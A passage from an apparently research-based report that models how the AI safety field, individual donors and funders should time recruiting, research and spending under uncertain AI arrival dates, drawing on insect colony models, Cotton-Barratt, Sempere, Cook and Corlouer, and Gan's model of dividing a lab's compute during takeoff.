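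The curves further down the table flatten more quickly. Under the last two, having no research is infinitely bad, so they can only rank plans and are not literal probabilities. Koshkin and colleagues proved that if V is a straight line or gets steeper as research accumulates, the best plan switches at most once, and abruptly. If V flattens, the best plan can include a mixed period.

If the planner knew that AI would arrive in year 10, the average date in this example, all four plans would switch abruptly at year 6. As before, uncertainty delays the first research to year 12 if V is a straight line. With the other curves, it moves the first research up to the start. But in every row, recruiting ends later under uncertainty, because AI may still be many years away. When the switch is gradual, the question of whether uncertainty makes it earlier or later therefore has no single answer.

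The initial burst of research happens because AI could arrive on the first day. If the field could count on some years without AI, it would recruit first and begin research near the end of that safe period. With a logarithmic V and g at 25 percent, the field is certain to go through a mixed period if the possible arrival dates after the safe period span more than 13.4 years.

A gradual transition can have other causes. In the recruiting model, diminishing returns to each year's effort produced one even with a straight-line V. McMorris and Ledder (2025), in *Optimal allocation of two resources in annual plants*, found a mixed period when a plant must divide both carbohydrates and mineral nutrients among shoots, roots and fruits. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) traces the periods of pure growth and pure reproduction to the assumption that the two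 are independent. The recruiting model similarly assumes that mentoring and research are separate activities, but in practice a trainee often learns by working on a mentor's research project. So a field that does both at once is not necessarily hedging against an early arrival.

### Insect colonies

Colonies of some bees and wasps live for one season and face the same choice. They can raise workers, who help raise more young, or males and future queens, who carry the colony's genes into the next year. Oster and Wilson argued in 1978 that random variation would always favour a gradual change from raising workers to raising males and future queens.

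Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, using a model of a colony whose season averages 50 foraging days. They maximised the geometric mean of yearly reproduction, which is equivalent to maximising its average logarithm. The best time to switch came earlier as the season became more variable. But the switch stayed abrupt when season length varied uniformly by up to 10 days either side of the average. The best plan included a mixed period only when that variation reached 15 days.

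Moderate variation in season length has little effect because the colony already spends the last part of an average season on reproduction alone. If a season ends somewhat early, the colony still has offspring. It needs to hedge only when the season might end before reproduction starts or soon after.

The bee *Lasioglossum malachurum* does switch gradually from raising workers to raising reproductive offspring. Five colonies near Würzburg, Germany, raised both at once for about 11 days. From weather and plant records, Mitesser and colleagues estimated that season length has a standard deviation of about five days. For that much variation, their model predicts an abrupt switch or, if season lengths follow a bell curve, a mixed period of less than five days. They concluded that hedging probably does not explain the bees' behaviour, and suggested limits on egg-laying or conflict within the colony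 instead.

An AI safety planner faces much more uncertainty than these bees. The length of the bees' season has a standard deviation of five days, a tenth of its average, whereas Ord's 80 percent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. If g is 25 percent, a field that planned for his median date of twelve years would start research at year 8, five years after the early end of that interval. The planner lacks the buffer that protects a bee colony, so a planner with a flattening V has good reason to start some research early.

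The insect model also produces a pattern like the one in the two-date example. When the season cannot end before a certain day but could end soon afterwards, the colony should produce a short burst of reproductive offspring just before that day, then go back to raising more workers. If the risk builds slowly instead, the burst disappears and the share devoted to reproduction rises almost steadily. A safety field should therefore plan a burst of research before a particular date only if it expects the hazard to jump at that date, for instance because a developer is about to start an unusually large training run.

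## Should one person or funder act earlier because others will join later?

So far we have assumed that a single planner controls the whole field's effort. An individual researcher or small donor controls almost none of it and can only choose when to add their own contribution as the field grows at its own pace. They may have good reason to spend everything now even if total spending ought to rise for years.

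### What an extra year of work is worth

Suppose the field grows at rate g, which here means the growth that actually happens. One more person-year adds less research as the field gets more crowded, and with returns exponent η this gain shrinks by (1 − η)g a year. The work also counts only if AI has not arrived, and the chance of that falls at the hazard rate h. Seen from today, the value of an extra person-year therefore falls at

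**h + (1 − η)g**

per year. With g at 25 percent, η at 0.5 and h at 5 percent, the rate is 17.5 percent, and the value halves in about four years. The hazard alone would take almost 14 years to halve it, so most of the urgency comes from the other people who will join. The table shows how long the value takes to halve in other cases, with h still at 5 percent.

| Growth of the field (g) | η = 0.3 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 |
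|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8 years | 6.9 years | 9.9 years |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 4.0 years | 6.9 years |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 2.8 years | 5.3 years |

It can still make sense for total effort to rise. If all safety money were in one fund earning 8 percent a year, the budget would rise by 6 percent a year under the growth rule for spending. A field whose spending grows by 25 percent a year is spending too little now compared with later, and a small donor can correct this slightly by giving now. If the donor waits four years, the money grows by 38 percent, but each dollar is worth half as much, so the gift loses about a third of its value.

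If total spending grew by exactly 6 percent a year, the donor could give in any year with the same result. So if enough small donors give early, they bring total spending closer to its best path, and giving early no longer has an advantage. The field can't just move later spending forward, because much of that money belongs to people who have not joined yet, and nobody can borrow it from them.

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, faced this choice as a donor who normally gives away half of each year's income. Many employees of the AI company Anthropic share Kaufman's priorities and might soon have billions to give between them. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and Kaufman has $200,000. Giving the second $100,000 now raises this year's total by 9 percent, while giving it next year raises that year's total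 by 1 percent. With η at 0.5, the second $100,000 buys about three times as much this year as it would next year.

Kaufman noted that Anthropic could fail, take years to go public, or have employees who prefer other causes. In any of these cases, the charity could expect less new money next year, so the reason to give early would be weaker.

### Why early arrival dates may deserve extra work

The calculation above assumes that returns diminish within each year. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) instead assumes that they diminish with the total work done before AI arrives. If AI arrives early, that total will be small, so an extra unit of work matters more. Only people working today can help in that case, whereas many people who join later can help prepare for a later arrival.

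The model compares work aimed at AI within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI in the 50 years after that ("later"). The chance of success is proportional to the logarithm of total resources, so one more unit adds an amount proportional to one divided by the total:

**value of extra work = chance of the scenario × relevance of today's work ÷ total resources the problem will receive**

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case because people can see nearer problems more clearly, and that the later case would receive ten times as many resources. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later case.

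This answer depends mainly on how quickly returns diminish. If every unit of work counted equally, the factor of ten would disappear, and work on the later case would be worth three times as much. If success rose with the square root of total resources, work on the two cases would be almost equally valuable, at a ratio of 1.04 to 1. Cotton-Barratt warned that the result depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

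The argument for acting early holds even if nobody joins later, though later entrants strengthen it. Suppose AI arrives in the middle of one of the two periods, in year 10 or year 45. Even if yearly effort never grew, the later problem would receive 4.5 times as much work as the earlier one, and extra work on the early case would still be worth 1.5 times as much as extra work on the late case. Growth of about 4 percent a year would raise the ratio of work from 4.5 to 10.

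Like the earlier results for a flattening V, this argument holds only if AI's arrival date is uncertain. If everyone knew the date, only yearly crowding would favour starting early.

In a steadily growing field where AI could arrive at any time, the two kinds of diminishing returns together lower the value of extra research at rate g. Total research grows at η × g, which lowers the value at that same rate, and yearly crowding lowers it by another (1 − η)g. The value of an extra person-year therefore falls at h + g, whatever η is. In the earlier example this is 30 percent a year, so the value halves every 2.3 years.

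Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that extra work attracts more work. If someone increases the total done so far by 1 percent, the total stays 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. With logarithmic returns, that increase helps equally whenever AI arrives. By the median estimate, the later case had received three times as much past work as the soon case, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Extra work on the later case is therefore worth about 1.5 times as much as extra work on the soon case.

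Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. The individual estimates varied too much to support a stronger conclusion. In the first model, combining the lowest estimate of each factor gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

The odds have changed since 2015. Under Ord's 2026 forecast, AI is more likely to arrive within 20 years than in the following 50, so this factor now favours near-term work as well. But a planner would now set the cutoff between "soon" and "later" much earlier, which the model allows.

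### Would the recruit have joined anyway?

The value of a recruit also depends on whether they attract others and whether they would have joined anyway. Suppose AI will arrive in exactly ten years, and a recruit either brings in nobody or starts a chain of recruits that grows by 25 percent a year without taking time from research. The last column adjusts for crowding in a field that also grows by 25 percent a year, with η at 0.5, and measures research in units of what a person-year adds today.

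| Recruit | Extra person-years | Value after crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Would have joined a year later; brings in nobody | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Would never have joined; brings in nobody | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Would have joined a year later; starts a growing line | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| Would never have joined; starts a growing line | 44.7 | 19.9 |

Recruiting someone a year earlier can be worth as much as recruiting someone who would otherwise never have joined. In the third row, everyone the recruit later brings in also arrives a year earlier, so the gain is a year of work by the recruit and all of those people when the group is largest.

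*How valuable is movement growth?* treats extra recruits as making all of a movement's later growth happen sooner. If a movement has 10,000 people, gains 10 a day, and will eventually have 100,000, finding 10 extra members puts it one day ahead of schedule. The 90,000 people still to come then each contribute one more day of work, which is about 25 years of work for each extra member. If the movement will stop growing at 20,000, each extra member adds less than three years.

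AI may arrive before the movement stops growing. The formula still holds if we replace the movement's eventual size with its size when AI arrives. For example, if AI arrives when a movement has 20,000 members, speeding up its growth is worth no more if it would have reached 100,000 members than if it would have stopped at 20,000. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so doubling their size may give much less than double the value.

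It is hard to tell which row of the table a real recruit belongs in. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) counts a job placement as growth only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Junior researchers compete for scarce mentors and posts, so the second condition could easily fail. Thomas-Walters examined 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison of participants with non-participants.

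The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* shows that participants' own reports are limited evidence of a fellowship's effect. Of the respondents, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Answers to another question suggested smaller effects, with 10 percent of alumni saying it had sped up publication by more than six months and 14 percent saying one to six months. Thomas-Walters points out that only 46 percent of alumni answered the survey, and that 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Those 30 percent might well have been keen enough to find another way into the field.

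Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster. According to the table's third row, this can be very valuable, but only if those people later bring in others. A few participants may also account for most of the benefit. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says the organisation would not exist without MATS.

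Thomas-Walters proposes measuring the effect by comparing applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. One reader objected that this would miss the top few participants, who may have more impact than the rest of a cohort combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find safety jobs without help. Programmes already hold the application scores, so they could start this comparison with little extra work. It would show whether to admit more people, but not whether a programme should exist.

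### Growing first or working now

Forethought argues that longer timelines give money, researchers and knowledge more time to compound. It reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year and says similar growth could plausibly last another 10 to 20 years. A decade at those rates would multiply resources by 2.6 to 9.3.

The main objection is that other people's resources grow too. Forethought itself expects governments and philanthropists to do more about AI takeover if they have longer to prepare, which would leave fewer good opportunities. If a contributor's resources grow at the same rate as the field, waiting pays only when

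**η × g > h**

With η at 0.5 and h at 5 percent, growth of 25 percent easily passes this test, while growth of 10 percent only breaks even. If success depends on the logarithm of total research, waiting is always worse, because the value of extra work then falls at the rate h + g while the contributor's resources grow only at the rate g.

Forethought replies that longer timelines may also create better ways to spend. Funders may have a period when they can hire as many human-level AI researchers as they can afford, all equally skilled, without having to recruit them. In this report's terms, this would raise η, so crowding would reduce the returns on large budgets by less.

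Many people still argue for concentrating on early arrival, because fewer people will have worked on safety by then and the risk of takeover may be higher. They can add that someone can do urgent research now and turn to long-term projects if AI has not arrived, but cannot do the reverse. Forethought accepts that direct work also builds a research community that can later move to other problems, but objects that people can't always postpone long-term work without loss. In the table above, delaying a growing line of recruits by one year loses 10.8 person-years, more than ten times the loss from the same delay to a recruit who brings in nobody.

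For an individual, Forethought compares how much they could reduce the risk of AI takeover under different arrival dates. Someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrives in 2027 for the earlier date to offer more leverage. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately may well meet this condition but doubts that funders can, so it advises direct workers to focus on earlier dates than funders should. The comparison leaves out how likely each date is, so a large difference in probability could still reverse the result.

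Ord thinks that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction. He wants the community to hold a portfolio that includes projects needing five years or more, such as building new research fields and organisations. His examples include Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations and which now has more than 10,000 members, and AI governance, which grew in ten years from an unfamiliar idea into a field with hundreds of practitioners. However, he chose these successes in hindsight and does not say how many similar projects failed.

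The arrival of other people also weakens Ord's case for long projects more than the risk of finishing too late does. His five-year book project kept 80 percent of its value after he allowed for AI arriving first. If the book's benefit were like that of ordinary research in a field growing by 25 percent a year, with η at 0.5, crowding would reduce the remaining value to 43 percent. The long project would then have to be about 2.3 times as good as the immediate alternative to match it. Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late, but he replies that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would remain the best about half the time.

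### Will newcomers be useful in time?

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety, makes the most direct case for growing the field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal argues that a person can almost double their lifetime impact by persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk. Bergal thinks many of the people large safety organisations are now hiring could achieve more by starting or joining groups that recruit and train others.

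In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. But respondents were describing their own careers to a funder of these programmes, and the survey doesn't separate people who would otherwise never have joined the field from those who would have joined a little later.

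When a reader asked whether short timelines undermine the case, Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, with high-school students the main exception. If training takes one year and uses half a researcher-year of a mentor's time, recruiting remains worthwhile until 18 months before a known arrival date. If training takes three years and the same amount of mentor time, the cutoff is three and a half years before arrival.

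Another reader, who expected AI to surpass top human experts by 2028, thought that perhaps half of the people who start in the next year would always be worse at research than the best AI systems. Others replied that AI tools will also help newcomers, and that safety workers have most of their impact by informing people and shaping policy. The reader agreed that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications, but added that newcomers who can't help with research will struggle to find mentors. A recruiter who expects AI to arrive soon therefore has a reason to look for people with policy or management experience.

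A more serious objection is that recruits may speed up AI. A commenter noted that earlier field-building could loosely be credited with the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders replied that anyone who counts those companies must also credit field-building with the broader movement to prevent AI catastrophes. They added that AI now attracts so much money and talent that a few more recruits would speed it up much less than before. A commenter from MATS said that eight times as many of its alumni work in safety jobs as in capability jobs.

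The calculations in this section assume that recruits don't change when AI arrives. If AI arrives one day earlier, a field of 1,000 researchers loses 1,000 days of work, or 2.7 person-years. A programme that adds 100 person-years of safety research to that field would lose the whole gain if it brought AI forward by about 36 days.

The expected growth in funding gives recruiters another reason to act now. As other donors arrive, each extra dollar becomes less useful, but people become more useful because someone has to spend the new money well. Suppose yearly research is proportional to people^0.5 × money^0.3, and the number of people grows by 10 percent a year while money grows by 40 percent. With a 5 percent hazard, the value of an extra dollar falls by 28 percent a year, while the value of an extra person-year rises by 2 percent. Under these assumptions, a donor should give early, preferably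 to organisations that are preparing to use larger sums, and a recruiter should start training the people whom later donors will want to fund.

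## What have models of AI safety funding calculated?

Four published models calculate a whole schedule for a single planner, rather than for a donor or recruiter who acts alone and takes everyone else's plans as given. Sempere's *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* covers a social movement that faces no deadline. The 2021 essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adds an unknown AI arrival date and the risk that safety research falls short. Cook and Corlouer divide a fund between research and influence over AI developers, and have a second model about using up skills and goodwill. Gan divides one lab's computing power during the months when AI overtakes human experts.

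| Model | What accumulates | What the planner chooses | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | People and money | How to divide both among recruiting, direct work and earning more money | Most benefit from direct work over an unlimited future |
| *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* | Money and research | Share of the money to spend each decade | Most value from the money left after AI arrives, if humanity survives |
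| Cook and Corlouer, main model | Money, research and influence | Yearly spending on research and on influence | Highest chance that AI goes well |
| Cook and Corlouer, alternate model | General capacity and short-lived direct work | How much capacity to use each year | Highest chance that AI goes well |
| Gan | AI capability and safety knowledge | Shares of computing power for capability research, safety and customers | Lowest chance of catastrophe, within limits on delay and lost customer service |

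### A movement with no deadline

In Sempere's model, people leave the movement at a constant rate, money earns a return, and labour becomes more productive as the wider economy grows. The planner adds up the benefit of direct work in every future year, discounting later years at a fixed rate. This rate covers any preference for earlier results and yearly risks such as losing the money, drifting away from the movement's values or dying in a catastrophe.

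The main results apply to a patient movement, which means one where

**discount rate < return on money − (curvature × productivity growth)**

Curvature measures how quickly the benefit of extra direct work diminishes. It is 0 if every unit adds the same amount, and 1 if the benefit rises with the logarithm of direct work. If money earns 6 percent, productivity grows by 2 percent and curvature is 1, a movement is patient only if its discount rate is below 4 percent. A safety movement would have to include the hazard of AI arriving in its discount rate, so a constant hazard of 5 percent alone would make it impatient.

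A patient movement increases its spending on recruiting and on direct work exponentially for as long as it exists. The two kinds of spending grow at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to whichever activity can more easily use money in place of people. If that activity is recruiting, the movement ends up in what Sempere calls a "Ponzi-esque" state, spending almost all its money on finding more members.

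The number of people, however, approaches a constant, because departures grow in proportion to the movement while recruitment grows more slowly. Suppose that 5 percent of members leave each year and that the movement recruits three times the square root of its membership. A movement of 100 people gains 30 a year and loses 5. At 3,600 people it gains and loses 180 a year, so it stops growing, and a movement of 10,000 would shrink.

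This result requires that doubling the number of recruiters produces less than double the recruits, and that no amount of money can make up the difference. If everyone in the movement recruited, and each person could always find one recruit every ten years, the movement would grow by 5 percent a year forever. It would also keep growing if the number of recruits depended on the square root of the product of people and money, because its size would then follow its recruiting budget. If that budget grew by 5 percent a year, the movement would eventually grow at the same rate.

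Determining which of these functions is right requires empirical evidence from outside the model. The movement's final size hardly matters to a planner who expects AI within 20 years. In the square-root example, the movement would still have only about 1,200 members after 28 years. But its growth rate would fall from 25 percent to 9 percent in the first ten years, which is a reason to stop recruiting sooner.

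As a patient movement's money grows faster than its membership, people become the scarce resource. Sempere therefore tentatively concludes that members should eventually recruit or do direct work instead of taking jobs just to earn money to donate. This conclusion applies only to the long run and allows for exceptions, such as members who can earn far more than they could contribute by working directly.

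### Spending that peaks near the median date

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a fund that can buy safety research or invest its money. If the total research is enough when AI arrives, humanity survives and the outcome's value is the logarithm of the fund's remaining money. If the research falls short, everyone dies and the value is zero. Nobody knows how much research will be enough.

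The model has six inputs: the initial fund, the return on investment, and the median and spread of two log-normal distributions, one for AI's arrival date and one for the amount of research needed. To keep the calculation manageable, the model sets spending once a decade and covers only two centuries.

| Median arrival date | Best plan |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | Spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
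| Around 2050 | Invest at first if AI is very unlikely to arrive soon, spend up to 3% a year near the median, then less |
| In 100 years | Spend nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The 2050 median for AI arrival came from surveys available in 2021. With that date, planned spending rises and then falls. If the median is instead ten years away, spending is concentrated at the start, because the fund doesn't have a decade to wait first.

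The log-normal distribution of AI's arrival date largely explains why spending rises and then falls. It makes arrival in the near future very unlikely, so early on it is better to invest money than to spend it. Later, each decade without AI suggests that AI is still further off, so spending becomes less urgent. By then the fund has also paid for a good deal of research, and further research is less likely to make the difference.

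Spending can rise even as the share of the fund being spent falls. If a fund of $100 million earns 5 percent a year and spends 30 percent in one decade, it will have $114 million at the start of the next. Spending 20 percent of that would be $23 million, less than the $30 million of the decade before, but spending more than about 26 percent would be an increase in dollars.

The spending rates are low because leftover money has value. In an earlier draft it had none, and the fund spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. The fund still spent faster when timelines were shorter, so that conclusion seems fairly robust. The rates are less robust because the logarithm makes them depend on the unit of money. Losing half of a $1 billion fund reduces the value of survival by 3 percent if the fund is measured in dollars, but by 10 percent if it is measured in millions of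 dollars, so the planner should be much more reluctant to spend in the second case.

A commenter asked what the model implies for labour, which seemed scarcer than money in safety work. The author first answered that nobody can save labour for later, then agreed that recruiting is a way of investing it. The author reran the model, assuming the field had 1 percent of the labour it would probably need, a 20 percent yearly return on capacity-building and a median AI arrival date of 2050. The best plan was to put all labour into capacity-building until 2050, and then put about 30 percent of each decade's labour into research.

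This version treats researchers like money, so they disappear once they do some research. The author then tried keeping them in the field, except for 3 percent a year who retire or quit. The field still spent three decades entirely on capacity-building. It then put about 30 percent of its labour into research until 2080, before returning almost completely to capacity-building. The author was not sure this change modelled the idea correctly.

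The planner waits so long because the field starts tiny and grows rapidly without limit. At 20 percent a year, a field takes 25 years to grow from 1 percent of the labour it needs to 100 percent. Early research would hardly affect the chance of success, so the planner forgoes it, even though AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving before research begins. The final return to capacity-building makes little sense for a safety field. The model still assigns value to whatever is left when AI arrives, which here means people who never did any research.

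### Research, influence and the chance of success

Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model in October 2022. Let K be the fund's money, x its yearly spending on research and z its yearly spending on influence. R and I are the stocks of research and influence. With the inputs they chose, the stocks change as follows:

**dK/dt = r(t) × K − x − z**

**dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R**

**dI/dt = c(t) × z^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I**

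The fund's growth rate r(t) falls from 20 to 8.5 percent. Doubling spending on research produces 23 percent more research a year. Doubling spending on influence produces only 15 percent more influence, although existing influence makes further influence easier to gain. The last terms in the equations for R and I are their yearly losses of usefulness. The factor c(t) makes influence more expensive as other groups compete for developers' attention. The modelers guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

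Research and influence together determine preparedness, P:

**P = (w × R^0.3 + (1 − w) × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)**

where w is the weight on research. The exponent of 0.3 means that research and influence can partly replace each other, but a planner does better with some of both. Good safety methods achieve little if no developer uses them. The chance of success, Q, then follows an S-shaped curve:

**Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))**

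P₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder maximises the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, discounted by 2 percent a year for other catastrophes.

Cook and Corlouer tried median arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for artificial general intelligence. The Metaculus median in October 2022 was 2040. They also tried three levels of difficulty. If AI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The table gives the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund. The figures in brackets show how much higher the chance of success is than with constant spending of 4 percent a year.

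| Median arrival date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5% (+2%) |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year, less than in any of these cases. In the best spending plan, about half the money goes to research and half to influence, though influence spending falls faster after 2030 as the price of influence rises.

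The fund can grow even when the spending rate is high. At the assumed growth rates, it would earn an average of 14 percent a year until 2030. If it spent 12 percent a year, it would be about a fifth larger by 2030, but at 30 percent it would shrink to just over a quarter of its initial size. The plans for a 2030 median therefore spend more in the early years, both in dollars and as a share of the fund, while some of the slower plans allow dollar spending to keep rising.

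The S-shaped curve explains why difficulty has opposite effects in different rows. If AI is likely by 2030, the funder has no time to save, so a harder problem requires faster spending. If the median arrival date is 2050, a funder facing a hard problem can save until it has enough money to make a difference. In the hard 2030 case, spending 35 percent instead of 4 percent raises the chance of success by only 12 percent, because even at the faster rate the funder has too little time to move far up the curve.

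Cook and Corlouer found that a fund should spend at a lower rate when its money grows more slowly, which contradicts the simple spending rule. Under that rule, with a constant hazard of 20 percent and η at 0.5, a fund whose growth drops from 10 to 5 percent should spend 35 percent of its money each year instead of 30. The curve probably also explains this result. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with poorer prospects is further from the steep part of the curve and responds like a funder who started with less money.

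The rising price of influence favors spending earlier. Their guesses imply that a dollar bought about 8 percent less influence each year between 2017 and 2022. If that continued once the fund's growth had slowed to 8.5 percent a year, saving a dollar for a year would buy almost no extra influence. Influence also fades, which favors spending later, since influence bought early may be gone when AI arrives. If influence matters a lot and research can't replace it, spending early can still be better even when the median forecast for AI's arrival is 2050.

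In the model's main case, a fund with 10 percent more money has a 4.7 percent higher chance of success. The best schedule is generally 5 to 15 percent better than spending only what the fund earns, so good timing is worth about as much as having a tenth to a third more money. A funder who could find a much better project or attract another large donor might gain more from that than from perfecting the schedule.

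The initial fund of $4 billion depended heavily on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Without it, the same method would give about $2 billion. Cook and Corlouer calculated that halving the fund lowers the discounted chance of success from 32 to 22 percent.

They also considered a warning shortly before AI arrives, which would let the funder spend some of its remaining money quickly. Spending 10 percent of the fund over six months made the result 36 percent better, and spending 20 percent over a year made it 56 percent better. Unexpectedly, the chance of a warning also raised the best spending rate before the warning.

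The sizes of these gains are unreliable because they also depend on the unit of money. The returns exponent for research falls from 0.3 before the warning to 0.05 after it. At spending of $100 million a year, the research rate before the warning is about three times the rate after it if spending is measured in millions of dollars, but 100 times if it is measured in dollars. The main results avoid this problem because they assume no warning.

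### Why the heaviest use comes after the most likely date

In the alternate model, the funder uses up capacity (skills, people and trust) to do direct work, such as applying safety ideas to current AI systems. If x is now the amount of capacity used each year, the stock of direct work, C, changes by

**dC/dt = c(t) × x^0.3 − 0.5 × C**

Half of direct work fades in 17 months. Unused capacity again grows by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent later. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of direct work alone.

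If the median arrival date for AI is 2030, the best plan uses 5 to 10 percent of capacity each year. If the median is later, the plan uses at most about 3 percent for now and waits to use more. In every case, the heaviest use begins after the most likely arrival date. One reader of the article suggested that this result might refute the model.

The result is easier to understand if we reconstruct the forecasts. Cook and Corlouer fitted each log-normal curve to two points, such as a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2060. Counting time from 2022 gives the following:

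| Median arrival date | Most likely date | Chance that AI arrives after the most likely date | Fastest yearly fall in the arrival density | Growth of capacity at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2024 | 89% | 13.5% | 27% |
| 2040 | 2027 | 87% | 5.7% | 21% |
| 2050 | 2033 | 83% | 3.6% | 20% |

In these forecasts, the most likely date for AI's arrival is long before the median. A funder with a 2040 median who saved all their money to spend in 2027 would have an 87 percent chance of acting too early, and most of the work would lose its value within a few years. Spending that peaks after 2027 could still peak near the median, as readers would probably have expected.

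Growth then delays the peak further, as it does for other short-lived work. In all three forecasts, capacity grows faster than the arrival density ever falls, even after the 2 percent discount. The build-up eventually ends because the curve is S-shaped. Once direct work makes success almost certain, the funder needs only enough new work to replace what fades.

The late peak does not refute the model, but there is good reason to be suspicious of it. The growth rates imply that unused capacity would become almost 100 times as large by 2040, and it is hard to believe that a community's skills and trust could grow that much. If capacity grew by only 5 percent a year, and success rose in proportion to direct work, the use of very short-lived work in the 2040 case would first peak in about 2029, only a year or two after the most likely date for AI to arrive. The log-normal forecast also keeps early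 use very low, because the 2040 curve gives AI less than a half percent chance of arriving in the first year.

### One plan for many possible inputs

All these schedules assume that the funder knows the inputs. In November 2022, Cook and Corlouer added a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws nearly all the inputs at random many times, and used it to search for the plan with the best average result. The best fixed-share plan spends 4 to 6 percent each year. If the share can change once, in 2030, the best plan spends about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards.

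These rates are near the bottom of the 5 to 35 percent range because a fixed rate has to work for late as well as early arrival. A fund that spent 30 percent a year would have about 2 percent of its initial money left after 20 years. Funders who are confident that AI will arrive soon can justify a much higher rate, but funders who are unsure should not simply copy the plan for the 2030 case. In the simulation, the 4 percent plan is also at the edge of the best range, although it did badly in some earlier comparisons.

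The simulation still supports spending more than funders did in 2022. It lets the funder spend money after a last-minute warning, and Cook and Corlouer thought the best spending rates would probably be higher without this option. They also warned that they had drawn few samples.

They thought the main model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AI to arrive late, was that it leaves out outside research. Universities or companies may solve safety problems without the funder's help. Leaving out their work is harmless if they do very little, and the funder's schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal. The model is least useful between these extremes, where a funder might do best by supporting work that outsiders will later expand.

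In the model, spending also has no effect on when AI arrives, although influence over developers might delay it and publicity might bring it forward. Returns to spending are constant over time, so the model leaves out the benefit of funding new organisations that can later use more money. The omission could affect the early years most, because even if good projects are scarce then, a funder who builds such organisations may be able to spend well later.

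The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The program does not always find the best schedule. In the results, funders should spend faster if research becomes either more expensive or cheaper as it accumulates, and this remained unexplained. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

### Safety compute during an AI takeoff

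Gan's model covers a much shorter period. It begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, an AI lab initially gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and does not present them as estimates.

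A regulator chooses how the lab should divide its compute to minimise the chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and no capability milestone can be more than 12 months late.

Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same proportion, so a unit of knowledge is most valuable at the start, when all the danger is still ahead. Compute for customers becomes more valuable over time, because a given share of a growing total serves more people with better models. The regulator should move compute between the two uses until the last unit is worth the same in both.

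Proposition 4 turns this comparison into a growth rate. Safety and customer service both have square-root returns, so if safety becomes half as valuable relative to customer service, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall to a quarter. The ratio changes at

**2 × (growth of safety productivity) − 2 × (current hazard ÷ total hazard still ahead) − growth of compute + 2 × discount rate − growth of model quality**

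Safety productivity is the amount of knowledge that a month of safety work produces at the lab's initial safety share. If it stays constant, the ratio falls. Compute grows by 11.6 percent a month and twice the discount rate is 0.5 percent, so the ratio falls by at least 10.5 percent a month before we count the other two terms. This result applies only while the regulator can change both shares, which it cannot do, for example, after safety has reached the model's minimum share of 5 percent.

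The ratio rises if safety research becomes productive quickly enough. The condition is

**growth of safety productivity > (current hazard ÷ total hazard still ahead) + half the growth of compute − discount rate + half the growth of model quality**

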